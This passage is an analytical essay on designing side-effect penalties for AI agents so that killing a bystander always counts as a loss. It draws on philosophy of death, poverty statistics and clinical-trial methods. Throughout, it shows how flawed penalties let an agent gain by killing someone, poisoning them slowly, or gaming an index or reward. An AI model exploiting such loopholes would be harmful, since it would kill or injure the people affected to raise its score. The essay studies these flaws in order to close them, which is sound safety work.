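Lucretius argued that death is nothing to regret. None of us minds having missed the time before birth, so if the time after death will be the same, we have no reason to mind missing that either. A more recent version of this argument is aimed at the deprivation account. Being born earlier and dying later would both make a life longer, so someone who cares only about its length should want both equally.

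Nagel replies that Bo would have had more years if he hadn't died, but that a child born a century before Bo would have been somebody else. One person's possible lives can continue in different ways, but they must all share the same beginning. Bo's date of birth therefore didn't deprive him of anything.

Frozen embryos make this less certain. If a clinic had implanted an embryo earlier instead of keeping it frozen for decades, the same person would apparently have been born sooner. According to the encyclopedia, Frederik Kaufman answers that the same human organism might have existed earlier, but the same person couldn't have, because a person depends on a particular stream of consciousness.

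Nagel came to doubt his own reply. In a footnote, he describes Robert Nozick's fantasy that people grow from spores that could have hatched thousands of years earlier. We might regret missing those years, but we wouldn't feel about them the way many people feel about death. Nagel concluded that an account based on lost possibilities leaves something out.

Derek Parfit's explanation is that we care more about goods in our future than in our past. The encyclopedia adds that we can make plans only for the future. Both explanations concern how people feel about death, which a penalty doesn't have to measure. McClure's reply, that a person has only one past at any moment but several possible futures, is more useful here. Nothing the robot does can change when Bo was born, so the baseline and the outcome contain the same past, which cancels out just as Hilda's first 25 years did.

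The symmetry would matter if the penalty also counted agents who never existed. A designer who treated non-existence before birth and after death alike would have to count neither as a loss, which lets the robot kill Bo without penalty, or count both, which requires the sum to include everyone who might have existed.

Suppose Ana and Ben would have conceived a child tonight if the robot had stayed idle. The robot's delivery delays them, and tomorrow they conceive a different child. If the first child would have had 80 years worth 6 each, its absence adds 480 to the penalty, more than twice as much as killing Hilda at 25. The second child's good life doesn't reduce this, because the penalty counts only losses, so the penalty would deter the robot from making almost any delivery.

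The deprivation account avoids this because nobody bears the loss of the first child's life, just as nobody does in Broome's example of the childless couple. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, agrees that there is nobody for whom never existing is worse than existing.

### Connections with a later self

Suppose a newborn, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old would each live to 85, and each year would be worth 5 to them. By Hilda's formula, they lose 425, 300 and 25 respectively if they die now. The newborn's death is therefore the worst of the three, and the worst time for anyone to die is immediately after they begin to exist.

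McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, calls this formula the Life Comparative Account and finds its implication hard to believe. He notes that the Global Burden of Disease study, an attempt to measure the harm different diseases do, uses this account and counts lives from birth. The study therefore implies that saving a certain number of very premature infants takes priority over saving a greater number of children aged about ten, which McMahan considers a terrible mistake.

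On his own Time-Relative Interest Account, the misfortune also depends on how closely the person who dies would have been connected with their later self. The connections he has in mind include memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character. He doesn't give an equation, but a simple version is

loss = c(1)w(1) + c(2)w(2) + …

where w(t) is the value of the tth lost year and c(t), from 0 to 1, is the strength of the connection between the person at death and in that year. If every c is 1, the result is the same as on the Life Comparative Account. If the average connection is 0.02 for the newborn, 0.6 for the 25-year-old and 0.9 for the 80-year-old, the losses are 8.5, 180 and 22.5. The newborn's death has gone from the worst of the three to the least bad.

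McMahan's reason for counting connections comes from a thought experiment of Parfit's. A man's body is dying, and a surgeon transplants each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, so he seems to have ceased to exist, yet what happened to him is much more like surviving twice than like dying. Parfit concluded that our reason to care about our own future comes from these psychological relations, not from being the same person. The relations can be strong or weak, unlike identity, which is all or nothing.

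An ordinary discount factor can't have the same effect, because it reduces the value of a year according to how far away the year is, regardless of who would live it. If all years are equally good, the bystander with more years ahead still loses more, so the newborn's death still counts as the largest loss.

For machines, the size of the loss depends on which kind of connection counts. Parfit thought that a perfect replica could preserve what matters, but McMahan requires the connections to run through the same functioning brain. Suppose the robot destroys a computer running an artificial bystander, and someone restores an exact copy on another machine. Parfit's view suggests the bystander has lost nothing important, while a machine version of McMahan's condition would count its whole future as lost.

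McMahan's account also brings back the problem from the corridor. Suppose the robot injures the newborn in a way that lowers each of its 85 years by 2, or 170 in total. With the same average connection of 0.02, the loss is 3.4, which is far too little for a lifelong injury. McMahan once answered that an injury frustrates the strong interests the child will have later, while death prevents those interests from arising. If the penalty follows this answer, it counts the injury at 170 and the death at 8.5. The robot's penalty for injuring the newborn is then twenty times its penalty for killing it.

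McMahan used this difference to explain how injuring a fetus can be seriously wrong even if abortion is permissible. He now thinks the explanation often fails, because an early injury can change whom the child meets and what she comes to value. As an adult, she may reasonably prefer the life she has to a healthier one that would feel like somebody else's. *O dano da morte* (2024), a Portuguese-language paper, argues that defenders of the account can answer three other counterexamples by considering certain future interests.

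Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, raises a problem for each of two readings of McMahan's account. One problem is that the ranking of lives can be circular. Write a life of up to three stages as a list of welfare levels. The life (1, −1, 4) is better than (1, 1, 1) because its total is higher, and (1, 1, 1) is better than (1), a life that ends after the first stage. But if connections are weak enough, ending the life after the first stage is better than continuing to (1, −1, 4). With connections of 0.5 to the second stage and 0.1 to the third, for example, continuing is worth −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1.

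McMahan replies that the ranking mixes two kinds of claim, since the last comparison concerns a person's interest at one time and the others concern how good a life is. That may settle the philosophical objection, but a penalty that used both measures could be exploited. Suppose the penalty uses a stepwise baseline, measures a change to a living bystander by the value of their whole life, and measures a death by the future stages it removes, weighted by connections. Killing someone who is heading for (1, 1, 1) is then a loss of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. But the robot can avoid any penalty by first putting them on course for (1, −1, 4), which raises the total, and then killing them before the second stage, which counts as a gain of 0.1.

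Tim Campbell constructed another circle, which McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, accepts:

| Option | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies in infancy | Dies at 80 |
| Y | Dies at 30 | Dies at 80 |
| Z | Dies at 70 | Dies in infancy |

Y is better than X because Alex gains 30 years and Ben loses nothing. Z is better than Y if saving a 30-year-old matters more than saving an infant. But X is better than Z because it saves the infant who will live longer, so the rankings form a circle. McMahan thinks the circle is harmless because the same years matter more in some comparisons than in others. A designer who wants to give each outcome one fixed score can't accept the circle, because no three numbers can satisfy Y > X, Z > Y and X > Z.

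### Plans and desires

The size of the loss could instead depend on what the person wanted. *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (McMahan 1992) discusses a desire-based account, on which death is bad only because it frustrates desires.

According to the encyclopedia, Bernard Williams held that only some desires give us a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to die may still want good food while she is alive, but that desire doesn't give her a reason to stay alive. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life does have such a reason, because he can help her if he survives. Williams called desires like the father's categorical, and thought death was a misfortune when it came early enough to thwart them.

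On a measure that counts only categorical desires, years of pleasure don't matter in themselves. If Hilda had no such desires, her death at 25 would be no loss, despite the 180 she would have gained by living. The cat in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment might also lose nothing, if all a cat wants is to be fed and comfortable while it lives. Someone with a week left could lose a great deal by dying now, if that week would have been enough to finish a book they wanted to finish.

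George Pitcher's view that a thwarted desire harms people for as long as they have it could also affect the size of the loss. If the harm grew with time, thwarting an ambition that someone had held for forty years would be worse than thwarting an equally strong one formed last month. An older person might then lose more than a younger one.

Williams also thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires and become unbearably bored. If he is right, the loss from death doesn't keep growing with the length of the life ahead, even without a discount factor. One reply in the encyclopedia is that people could gradually replace their old interests with new ones, and that many of us would welcome this.

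Steven Luper points out that death also prevents new desires, which makes a large difference for the very young. A newborn has few desires about the future but would have formed many more over its lifetime. The table compares the four measures, assuming that the 25-year-old has many plans and the 80-year-old has a few. The encyclopedia doesn't rank these deaths by desires, so the last two rows are inferences from the views it describes.

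| Measure of the loss | Newborn | 25-year-old | 80-year-old | Worst death first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Comparative Account | 425 | 300 | 25 | Newborn, 25, 80 |
| Time-Relative Interest Account | 8.5 | 180 | 22.5 | 25, 80, newborn |
| Present desires only | Almost none | Many | A few | 25, 80, newborn |
| Present and future desires | A lifetime of new ones | Many, and 60 years of new ones | A few, and 5 years of new ones | Probably newborn, 25, 80 |

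The second row depends heavily on the newborn's average connection with its later life. If that average is above about 0.05, the newborn's death is worse than the 80-year-old's, and if it is above about 0.42, the newborn's death is the worst of the three. The last row could also change if thwarting a plan that someone already has matters much more than preventing a new one.

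## How do poverty statistics and clinical trials count the dead?

Economists who measure poverty and statisticians who analyse medical trials have also had to decide what number to give someone who has died. If they leave the dead out, deaths can make a country look less poor or a drug look more effective. Both fields have developed corrections and applied them to real data.

### The mortality paradox

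The simplest measure of poverty is the headcount ratio, the share of living people whose income is below a poverty line. The economist Amartya Sen complained in 1976 that taking money from the poor leaves this ratio unchanged. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) point out a worse problem, that the ratio falls when a poor person dies. The version published in 2007 describes the death as happening "because of poverty", but the ratio falls whatever the cause. Later writers call this the mortality paradox.

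Economists often use a broader family of measures, named after James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke:

P = (1/n) · Σ over the poor of ((z − y)/z)^α

Here n is the number of people, z is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income. P is the headcount ratio when α is 0 and the poverty gap index when α is 1. The poverty gap index also accounts for how far each poor person falls below the line. Higher values of α give more weight to the poorest.

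Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, show that a death can move the index either way once α is above 0, so Kanbur and Mukherjee's statement that the paradox affects the whole family is too simple. Suppose the poverty line is 10 and two people have incomes of 1 and 9. Their shortfalls, as fractions of the line, are 0.9 and 0.1, and the index at α = 1 is the average, 0.5. If the poorer person dies, the index falls to 0.1, but if the other dies, it rises to 0.9. As with the average in the corridor, a death improves the index only if the person was worse off than average.

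### Keeping the dead in the count

Kanbur and Mukherjee's solution is to keep people in the count after they die. They choose a normal lifespan L, around 80 years, and include everyone born within the last L years, alive or dead. They note that without such a limit, deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages might count toward poverty today.

To see what the repair does, they assume that incomes never change and that whenever someone dies, exactly one new person takes their place at the same income. If people with income Yᵢ live for lᵢ years, the count at that income is L/lᵢ, rounded up to a whole number, which they write as I(L/lᵢ). The adjusted index is

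P = (1/N) · Σ over the poor of I(L/lᵢ) · ((z − Yᵢ)/z)^α

where N is the sum of I(L/lᵢ) over all incomes, rich and poor.

In an invented example, L is 80 and the poverty line is 10. One poor person has an income of 5 and a lifespan of 40, and one rich person has an income of 20 and a lifespan of 80. The poor person's income counts twice, once for the person living on it and once for a predecessor who would still be alive with a normal lifespan. The rich person's income counts once, so N is 3.

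| | Living people only | With the missing person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are poor | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Poverty gap index | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If the poor person also lived to 80, both figures would return to their old values. Short lives among the poor therefore increase measured poverty instead of hiding it. But the rounding makes the index crude. Any lifespan from 40 to 79 gives a count of 2, so raising the lifespan of a country's poor from 40 to 79 would not improve the index.

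The dead person in this example keeps the income of 5. In a second version, which follows people through their lives, Kanbur and Mukherjee give the dead a "proxy income" that can differ from what they earned when alive. An early death leaves measured poverty unchanged if the two incomes are equal and raises it if the proxy is lower. They never let the proxy exceed the living income, because they assume people are better off alive.

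In one example, two populations have a normal lifespan of 100 years, and the poor in both have just enough to subsist while alive and a proxy income of zero for the years they lose. In the first population, 20% are poor and live for 50 years. In the second, 15% are poor and live for 30. The adjusted index multiplies the share who are poor by the fraction of the normal lifespan they lose, which gives 20% × 50/100 = 10% for the first population and 15% × 70/100 = 10.5% for the second. Measured poverty is therefore higher in the second population, even though a smaller share of it is poor.

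A proxy equal to the dead person's old income is enough for a statistician who only wants to keep deaths from hiding poverty. It would be useless in a side-effect penalty, because Bo's death would again count as no loss. The lower proxy also leaves out some deaths. Kanbur and Mukherjee give people who were never poor a proxy above the poverty line, so a rich person's early death adds nothing to the index.

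They also suggest a separate rule for migrants, who leave the population without dying. The statistician enters an income exactly at the poverty line for the years a migrant spends elsewhere, so those years add no poverty. A program that records only who is missing can't apply this rule, because its records don't show whether a missing person died or moved away.

### What income should the dead have?

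*Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) argues for assigning a "welfare-neutral income" to everyone who died early, including people who were never poor. This is the neutral level expressed in money, the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. In Belgian data, counting the dead at their former incomes raised poverty rates by about one percentage point, while counting them at the welfare-neutral income raised the rates by six or seven.

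Their 2016 paper repeats the comparison for people aged 60 and over in eleven European countries, using data from 2007. For each income class, they estimated how many more people would be alive if that class had survived as well as the richest class of the same sex in the same country. At 60, for instance, the poorest Estonian men could expect 11.7 more years and the richest 21.6. The number of men in the poorest class was therefore multiplied by 21.6/11.7, or about 1.85. These are the poverty rates for six of the countries, in per cent:

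| Country | Living people only | Dead at former income | Dead at welfare-neutral income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 5.5 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Sweden | 10.2 | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| Hungary | 10.7 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| Denmark | 13.0 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Estonia | 24.5 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Portugal | 24.9 | 25.5 | 27.8 |

Across all eleven countries, counting the dead at their former incomes adds between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points to the poverty rate, while counting them at the welfare-neutral income adds between 2.9 and 14. The income assigned to the dead therefore matters far more than the decision to include them. It can also change which group looks worst off. Among living Estonians over 60, 15.8% of men and 29.2% of women were poor, but including the dead at the welfare-neutral income raises the rates to 40.1% for men and 37.4% for women.

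The way Lefèbvre and colleagues calculate this income bears directly on the arbitrary constant in Bo's rewards. They assume that a year at income y is worth

u(y) = 5y^0.2 + δ

and that being dead is worth 0. The constant δ determines which lives count as worse than death. They set it with an estimate based on the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, which implies that at the average income, a 1% rise in income increases u by 0.346%. Solving u(y) = 0 then gives a welfare-neutral income of about 1.3% of the average. In euros, it ranges from 53 a year in Poland to 626 in Norway.

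So we might be able to estimate the constant from Bo's choices between safe and risky work, though not from his choices between tea and coffee. The estimate is fragile because it comes from people on ordinary wages, and the formula extends it to incomes on which hardly anyone in Europe could survive. A formula with a different shape could fit the same wages but give a different neutral level.

In *Too Young to Die*, Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021) object to assigning any income to the dead. They imagine two populations with the same living poor and the same number of early deaths, but the dead would have been poor in the first and comfortable in the second. They consider the two equally deprived, whereas a measure that gives the dead the incomes they would have had counts the first as poorer. On the deprivation account, the second population is worse off, because people who would have been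 comfortable lose more by dying. A penalty that assigned incomes to the dead in this way would treat the people with the best futures as the least important to keep alive.

### Adding years lost to years in poverty

An obvious alternative is to measure deaths separately and combine the result with the poverty rate. Baland and colleagues show why this can fail. In their example, two people are born each year, anyone who dies before the age of two has died too young, and the societies differ only in what has happened to the one-year-olds:

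| Society | Not poor | Poor | Dead too young | Poverty rate | Share dead | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each step down the table replaces one poor person with a dead one. The first replacement makes the average worse, and the second makes it better by the same amount. The poverty rate is a fraction of the living, while the share of dead is a fraction of everyone, living or dead, so the weight of a death depends on how many others have died. A penalty that added a term for each death to an average over the survivors would have the same defect.

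Baland and colleagues instead put both groups over one denominator:

deprivation = (p + γd) / (f + p + d)

Here f is the number of living people who aren't poor, p is the number who are, and d is the number who died too young and would still be below the age limit if they were alive. The weight γ (not a discount factor here) sets how much worse it is to lose a year than to spend it in poverty. With γ at 2, societies A, B and C score 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With γ at 1, all three score 0.5, so replacing a poor person with a dead one doesn't change the score.

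For the world as a whole, they use a related index that counts the years of life lost through each year's deaths. In a 2019 discussion paper, Baland, Decerf and Cassan concluded that ignoring early death understated total deprivation in 2014 by at least 30%. The published version raises this to at least 36% for 2015, when 705 million people in the developing world were poor and early deaths took away 402 million years of life. The 36% is 402/(705 + 402). The 2019 paper's own totals, 680 million and 390 million, also give about 36%, so the increase from 30% may reflect little change in the world.

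The "at least" comes from setting γ at 1, which treats losing a year as being as bad as spending it in poverty. If losing a year is twice as bad, the share rises to 53%. Baland and colleagues also prove that γ must be 1 or more to guarantee that extra deaths never reduce the index they use for these estimates.

An age limit brings the paradox back for anyone above it. The world estimate counts only years lost before the age of 50. Suppose four people are alive, two poor people aged 30 and 60 and two others aged 20 and 40. The first index is 2/4. If the 60-year-old dies, his death doesn't count as premature, so he disappears from both the numerator and the denominator, and the index improves to 1/3.

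Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2025), in *Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, propose a measure with no age limit:

PALE = LE · (1 − θH)

LE is life expectancy at birth, H is the headcount ratio, and θ is how bad a year in poverty is compared with a year of life lost. In Botswana, extreme poverty fell from 34% to 30% between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 64 years to 46. With θ set to 1, the measure falls from 42 years to 32.

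Their small example has two families in each of two societies. The rich family's members live for four years in both. The poor family's members live for one year in society A and three in society B, so the headcount ratio is 1/5 in A and 3/7 in B. Life expectancy is 2.5 in A and 3.5 in B. The adjusted figures, which the slides leave to the reader, are:

| θ | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
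| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

B is better if a year in poverty is worth more than being dead, and A is better if it is worth less. Baland and colleagues restrict θ to between 0 and 1, so an early death among the poor never counts as an improvement. They avoid the paradox by assuming that poor people's lives are no worse than death. That assumption about the neutral level seems right to me, but it doesn't come from the arithmetic.

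### When patients die before the measurement

A clinical trial divides patients at random between treatments so that the groups are alike at the start. Researchers can measure a later outcome, such as walking ability after six months, only in patients who are still alive, and the survivors in each group may no longer be alike.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. In each group, 50 patients are robust and score 60 for walking, and 50 are frail and score 20. Nobody dies on the placebo, and the average score is 40. The drug does nothing for walking but kills 30 of the frail patients. Its survivors average (20 × 20 + 50 × 60)/70, or about 48.6, so the drug seems to improve walking by 8.6 points. The same bias can make a good drug look bad, because saving frail patients lowers the survivors' average.

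Statisticians can avoid choosing a value for death by using a worst-rank score. They rank all the patients from best to worst outcome, with the dead below every survivor, and compare the two groups' ranks. If we pair a random patient on the drug with a random patient on the placebo, the patient on the drug does better in 25% of pairs and worse in 40%, with ties in the rest, so the drug now looks harmful. But the ranks don't show how much worse death is than a poor walking score, and ranking the dead last treats death as worse than survival in any condition.

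Intensive-care researchers often use a numerical score instead, called ventilator-free days. It is usually the number of days, out of the first 28, on which the patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator. Anyone who dies within the 28 days scores 0, even if they had been breathing unaided for weeks. No score can be below 0, so a patient who dies never scores higher than one who survives. The two can score the same, because a survivor who spends all 28 days on a ventilator also scores 0.

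The average can also hide deaths. Suppose 20% of patients die under one treatment and the survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, while 36% die under another and the survivors average 25. If each death counts as zero days, both treatments average 16. The second treatment's shorter ventilator time, five fewer days per survivor on average, offsets its 16 additional deaths per hundred patients.

The usual objection to composite outcomes, which merge death with other events, is that they can hide which event a treatment changed. DREAM, a trial of the drug rosiglitazone published in 2006, followed 5,269 adults at high risk of diabetes for about three years. Its main outcome was developing diabetes or dying, which happened to 11.6% of patients on the drug and 26.0% of those on a placebo. The death rates were 1.1% and 1.3%, so almost all of the difference came from diabetes. A reader who saw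 only the combined figures might have thought that the drug saved many lives.

ICH E9(R1), an international guideline for drug trials adopted in 2019, asks researchers to decide in advance how they will handle events such as death. One of its general strategies is to use whatever value a patient has later, regardless of the event. The guideline notes that this can't work for death, since no later value exists. Three of its other strategies can:

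- The composite strategy makes death part of the outcome, as a failure or a bad score.
- The while-alive strategy uses only measurements taken before death. It can suit a drug meant to relieve symptoms in dying patients.
- The principal-stratum strategy looks only at patients who would have survived on either treatment.

We can apply all three to the lethal drug, assuming that each patient's walking score stays the same for as long as they live:

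| Method | Drug | Dummy pill | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 48.6 | 40 | Gain of 8.6 |
| Composite, with death scored as 0 | 34 | 40 | Loss of 6 |
| While alive | 40 | 40 | None |
| Would survive on either | 48.6 | 48.6 | None |

The last two methods remove the false benefit but don't count the 30 deaths as a harm. One measures walking only before death, and the other measures it only in patients whom the drug wouldn't kill, so researchers have to report the deaths separately. The principal stratum is also hard to identify, because nobody can observe whether a frail patient who survives on the dummy pill would also have survived on the drug.

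A robot that simulates the results of its actions could observe both outcomes, at least in its model. But a penalty restricted to people who survive either way would still leave out Bo, who survives if the robot waits and dies if it kills him. A while-alive average would include him but ignore how long he lived.

### From a measure to an objective

Poverty indices and trial outcomes describe deaths that have already happened, and readers can check them against other figures. For example, a doctor who doubts a composite outcome can look up the number of deaths. But an agent chooses its actions using a single total that already combines deaths with other losses.

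Gaps that do little harm in a statistic could therefore do much more in a reward. A government is unlikely to kill poor 60-year-olds because an index stops counting early deaths at 50, but an agent rewarded for lowering that index would have a reason to. Similarly, suppose a hospital system is rewarded only for the total number of ventilator-free days. One patient will need a ventilator for the full 28 days, so he scores 0 whether he lives or dies. If giving his ventilator to another patient would raise that patient's score by 10, the system gains 10 by letting him die.

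## How can a penalty be written so that removal always counts?

A penalty that counts every removal needs a list of bystanders that the robot can't shorten and a number for each bystander who is gone. Even then, the robot may sometimes score best by killing someone, so a designer may also want to limit the probability of a removal directly. The corridor and Craft-World figures below extend the earlier calculations and don't come from published experiments.

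### Take the list from the baseline

In the corridor, killing Bo carried no penalty because the program looked up who was there after the action. The designer can make it look in the baseline instead:

penalty = Σ over i in N(baseline) of max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome)), with Vᵢ(outcome) = mᵢ if i is gone

The penalty assigns the imputed value mᵢ to a bystander that the robot has removed. Bo is alive in the baseline, so the sum includes a term for him whatever the robot does next. A programmer using PettingZoo would copy the `agents` list from the simulated baseline and loop over the copy.

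This change also helps a designer who averages losses, because the number to divide by no longer depends on the action. With the starting state as the baseline, shoving Bo causes an average loss of 2 even if the robot first switches on three cleaning robots. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot could still lower the average by switching them on at one step and shoving Bo at the next, when they are already on the list.

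The designer still has to choose mᵢ, since entering Bo's old value of 10 would again make his death no loss.

### Four values for a dead bystander

Suppose the worst life Bo could have gives him −2 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless life like that has a value of −2 / 0.1 = −20, the lowest he can have while alive. The neutral level is 0. Suppose also that the robot has another way down the corridor, by crushing Bo's spine and leaving him alive with a value of −15. Ana and Cy stay at 10 throughout.

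The designer could give a dead Bo the neutral level, as the deprivation account suggests, or, more harshly, the lowest value he could have while alive. The designer could also subtract a fixed amount K (10 in the table) from the neutral level, where K might stand for the wrong of killing him. The last option is to measure Bo's capability instead of his value, on a scale where no life can score below zero. If he has 3 bits of empowerment, the shove might leave him with 2 and the crushed spine with 1.

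| Value given to Bo after removal | Shove | Crush | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the program skips him | 0 + 6 + 0 | 0 + 25 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Neutral level: 0 | 0 + 6 + 0 | 0 + 25 + 0 | 0 + 10 + 0 |
| Lowest living value: −20 | 0 + 6 + 0 | 0 + 25 + 0 | 0 + 30 + 0 |
| Neutral level minus K: −10 | 0 + 6 + 0 | 0 + 25 + 0 | 0 + 20 + 0 |
| Capability: 0 bits | 0 + 1 + 0 | 0 + 2 + 0 | 0 + 3 + 0 |

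Each cell adds the losses of Ana, Bo and Cy in that order, and the last row is in bits.

All four choices make killing Bo worse than shoving him. With the neutral level, though, killing him carries a smaller penalty than crushing his spine. Someone who thinks death can be better than a terrible life may accept this ranking, but it is dangerous in a robot that can cause the terrible life. If the penalty applies only at the end of the task, a robot that has already crushed Bo's spine can lower its penalty from 25 to 10 by killing him.

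The fixed charge has the same problem when K is below 20. When K is 20 or more, the charge is at least as harsh as using the lowest living value, but it lets the designer choose K without claiming that a dead person is as badly off as a person in agony.

Using the lowest living value has the advantage that nobody has to find the neutral level. If we describe Bo's ordinary life as worth −1 a step instead of 1, his baseline drops from 10 to −10 and his lowest living value drops from −20 to −40, so the loss from killing him is still 30. But the designer has to say how bad a life could get. If the worst life on the original scale gives him −200 a step instead of −2, the loss rises from 30 to 2,010, and it's hard to see what evidence would show which figure is right.

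The capability scale has a known minimum, so that question doesn't arise, but the scale leaves out suffering. If the crushed spine left Bo in constant pain with all his options intact, he would still have 3 bits and the robot would receive no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment can also miss the replacement of one reachable state by another, because empowerment can stay the same. An agent that swaps the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase may therefore receive no penalty for destroying the sushi. Likewise, a robot could take away the one thing Bo cared about doing, give him something else to do, and leave his score unchanged.

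### When killing never carries a smaller penalty

Killing a bystander never carries a smaller penalty than leaving it alive in a bad state, whatever the baseline, if and only if mᵢ is no higher than the lowest value of Vᵢ over all states in which the bystander is alive.

To prove this, take any state s in which the bystander is alive. If mᵢ ≤ Vᵢ(s), then Vᵢ(baseline) − mᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(s). Replacing any negative side with 0 preserves the inequality, so removal is penalized at least as much as s. If mᵢ > Vᵢ(s) for some such s, then removal is penalized less than s whenever the bystander's baseline value is above Vᵢ(s).

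The condition allows mᵢ to equal the lowest living value. In that case, killing someone who is already at that level in the baseline adds no penalty, just as killing someone locked in a cupboard adds none on the capability scale. If mᵢ is set slightly lower, killing someone at the lowest living value does add a penalty.

In Craft-World, a high caring coefficient α₂ gave the acting agent more reason to remove the second agent. To prevent this, the designer might assign a removed agent −100, the reward that Alamdari and colleagues give a stranded agent. The acting agent's total for removing the second agent at the start is then −24 − c − 100α₂, where c is the effort of removal. When α₂ is 0.5, this total is −74 − c, compared with −41.5 for returning the key. When α₂ is 2, it is −224 − c, compared with −83 for letting the second agent go first. Removal therefore scores lower than the alternative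 at both coefficients, even if it takes no effort.

But an agent stranded without the key ends on −123, so −100 doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the acting agent has made its box and then loses the key down a drain before the second agent sets out. At a coefficient of 2, leaving the second agent stranded contributes −246 to the acting agent's reward and removing it contributes −200, so the acting agent gains 46 from removal, minus the effort. Even if the key isn't lost, −100 is too small a penalty for an agent that hardly cares about the other. At a coefficient of 0.012, removal without effort gives about −25.2 and returning the key about −25.4. With a penalty of −123, removal at best ties with stranding in the first case and is worse than returning the key in the second. The minimum may be lower than −123, since an agent that searched for longer before being stranded would lose more steps.

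Agents make a similar trade with their own safety. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on choosing the smallest penalty that makes an agent safe, gives an example in which the agent loses reward for as long as it stays in one of the safe states. If the penalty for the unsafe state is too small, the agent's best policy is to enter that state and stop losing reward. The smallest penalty that prevents this depends on the size of the environment, so a penalty that works in a small test environment may be too small in a larger one.

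Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, found another way to meet the condition. Each action has a cost until the agent reaches a goal, and the agent receives a penalty D if it enters a dead end, a state from which it can't reach the goal. They show that for any D, a state from which the goal is still reachable can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. For example, if D is 100 and the only available action costs 10.1 and leads to a dead end nine times in ten and otherwise to the goal, the expected cost is 10.1 + 90 = 100.1. They therefore cap the cost of every state at D, as if the agent could give up and take the penalty.

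The same cap would work for Bo. With the neutral level, if no injury may count for more than his death, crushing his spine and killing him both carry a penalty of 10. The designer doesn't need to know how bad a life can get. But the robot now has no reason to leave Bo at −5 instead of −15, because both losses exceed the cap.

Bo's value while he is alive must also account for a death that is already on its way. The earlier poison, which leaves him five more steps, lowers his value only to 4.1, a loss of 5.9. Killing him at once is now a loss of 30, so the robot would choose the poison. The designer can partly correct this by putting −20 at the end of Bo's shortened life. Discounted over five steps, the −20 becomes −11.8, so his value is about −7.7 and the loss is 17.7. The loss is still less than 30 because of discounting, and the difference grows with the delay. A poison that takes fifty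 steps to kill him causes a loss of only about 0.15. At a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step delay would reduce the loss by about 5%.

### Charging the whole loss at once

After Bo dies, he is missing from every later stepwise baseline, so a list of agents taken from those baselines no longer includes him. His death appears in only one comparison, and the penalty has to count the whole loss there.

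Removal always counts if the penalty is built from value functions. With a reward of 1 a step, a discount factor of 0.99 and the neutral level at 0, the robot's penalty for killing Bo is 100, his whole value. A penalty that compared his reward at each step would be 1 when the robot killed him and 0 afterwards. A designer could easily make this mistake, since Alamdari and colleagues switch from values to step-by-step rewards when all the agents act at the same time.

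The simulated idle futures that Krakovna and colleagues use to catch delayed damage need care for the same reason. They score each future by what they call its rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the robot stays idle. The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average. If V is Bo's full value of 100 in every state, the average is 100, as it should be. If a designer puts in his reward of 1 a step instead, the average is 1, and the designer has to drop the factor to get back to 100.

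If the baseline is inaction from the start, Bo stays on the list at every later step, so a penalty of 1 a step would continue after his death until the robot's task ended. The robot's total penalty would be about 18 for killing Bo with twenty steps to go and 1 for killing him at the last step.

Even a full lump sum can be smaller than the total penalty for drilling beside Bo's desk, which grows by 2 a step. With an imputed value of −20, killing him carries a penalty of 30, less than the undiscounted total for any job longer than fifteen steps. The robot should therefore discount its penalties at the same rate the designer used for Bo's value. With that discount factor of 0.9, the noise penalties can never add up to more than 2 / 0.1 = 20, so killing him first is always worse.

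### When one death spares many people

Suppose the robot has to move a cabinet along the corridor. It can roll the cabinet over Bo, which kills him; go through an office and disturb forty people, each of whom loses 1; or wait, miss a deadline and lose 100 units of task reward. With β at 1 and an imputed value of −20, the robot kills Bo because that gives a loss of 30, compared with 40 for going through the office and 100 for waiting.

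Raising the charge to 1,000 saves Bo here, but no finite charge rules out every trade of a bystander's death against losses to other people. In a larger building with 2,000 people in the office and a task worth 5,000, the robot would still kill Bo at a charge of 1,000. The condition proved above doesn't prevent this, because it only compares a bystander's death with the same bystander's survival.

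For a single, fully specified problem, a large enough penalty often exists. Kolobov and colleagues prove that each of their problems has a threshold for D, the penalty for reaching a dead end, above which the agent always minimizes its chance of reaching one. They know of no principled way to choose D, but they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess, and 500 was enough in their test problems. Their dead ends are failures of the agent's own task, but the theorem only requires that the agent can't recover from them, so a designer could treat Bo's death as a dead end.

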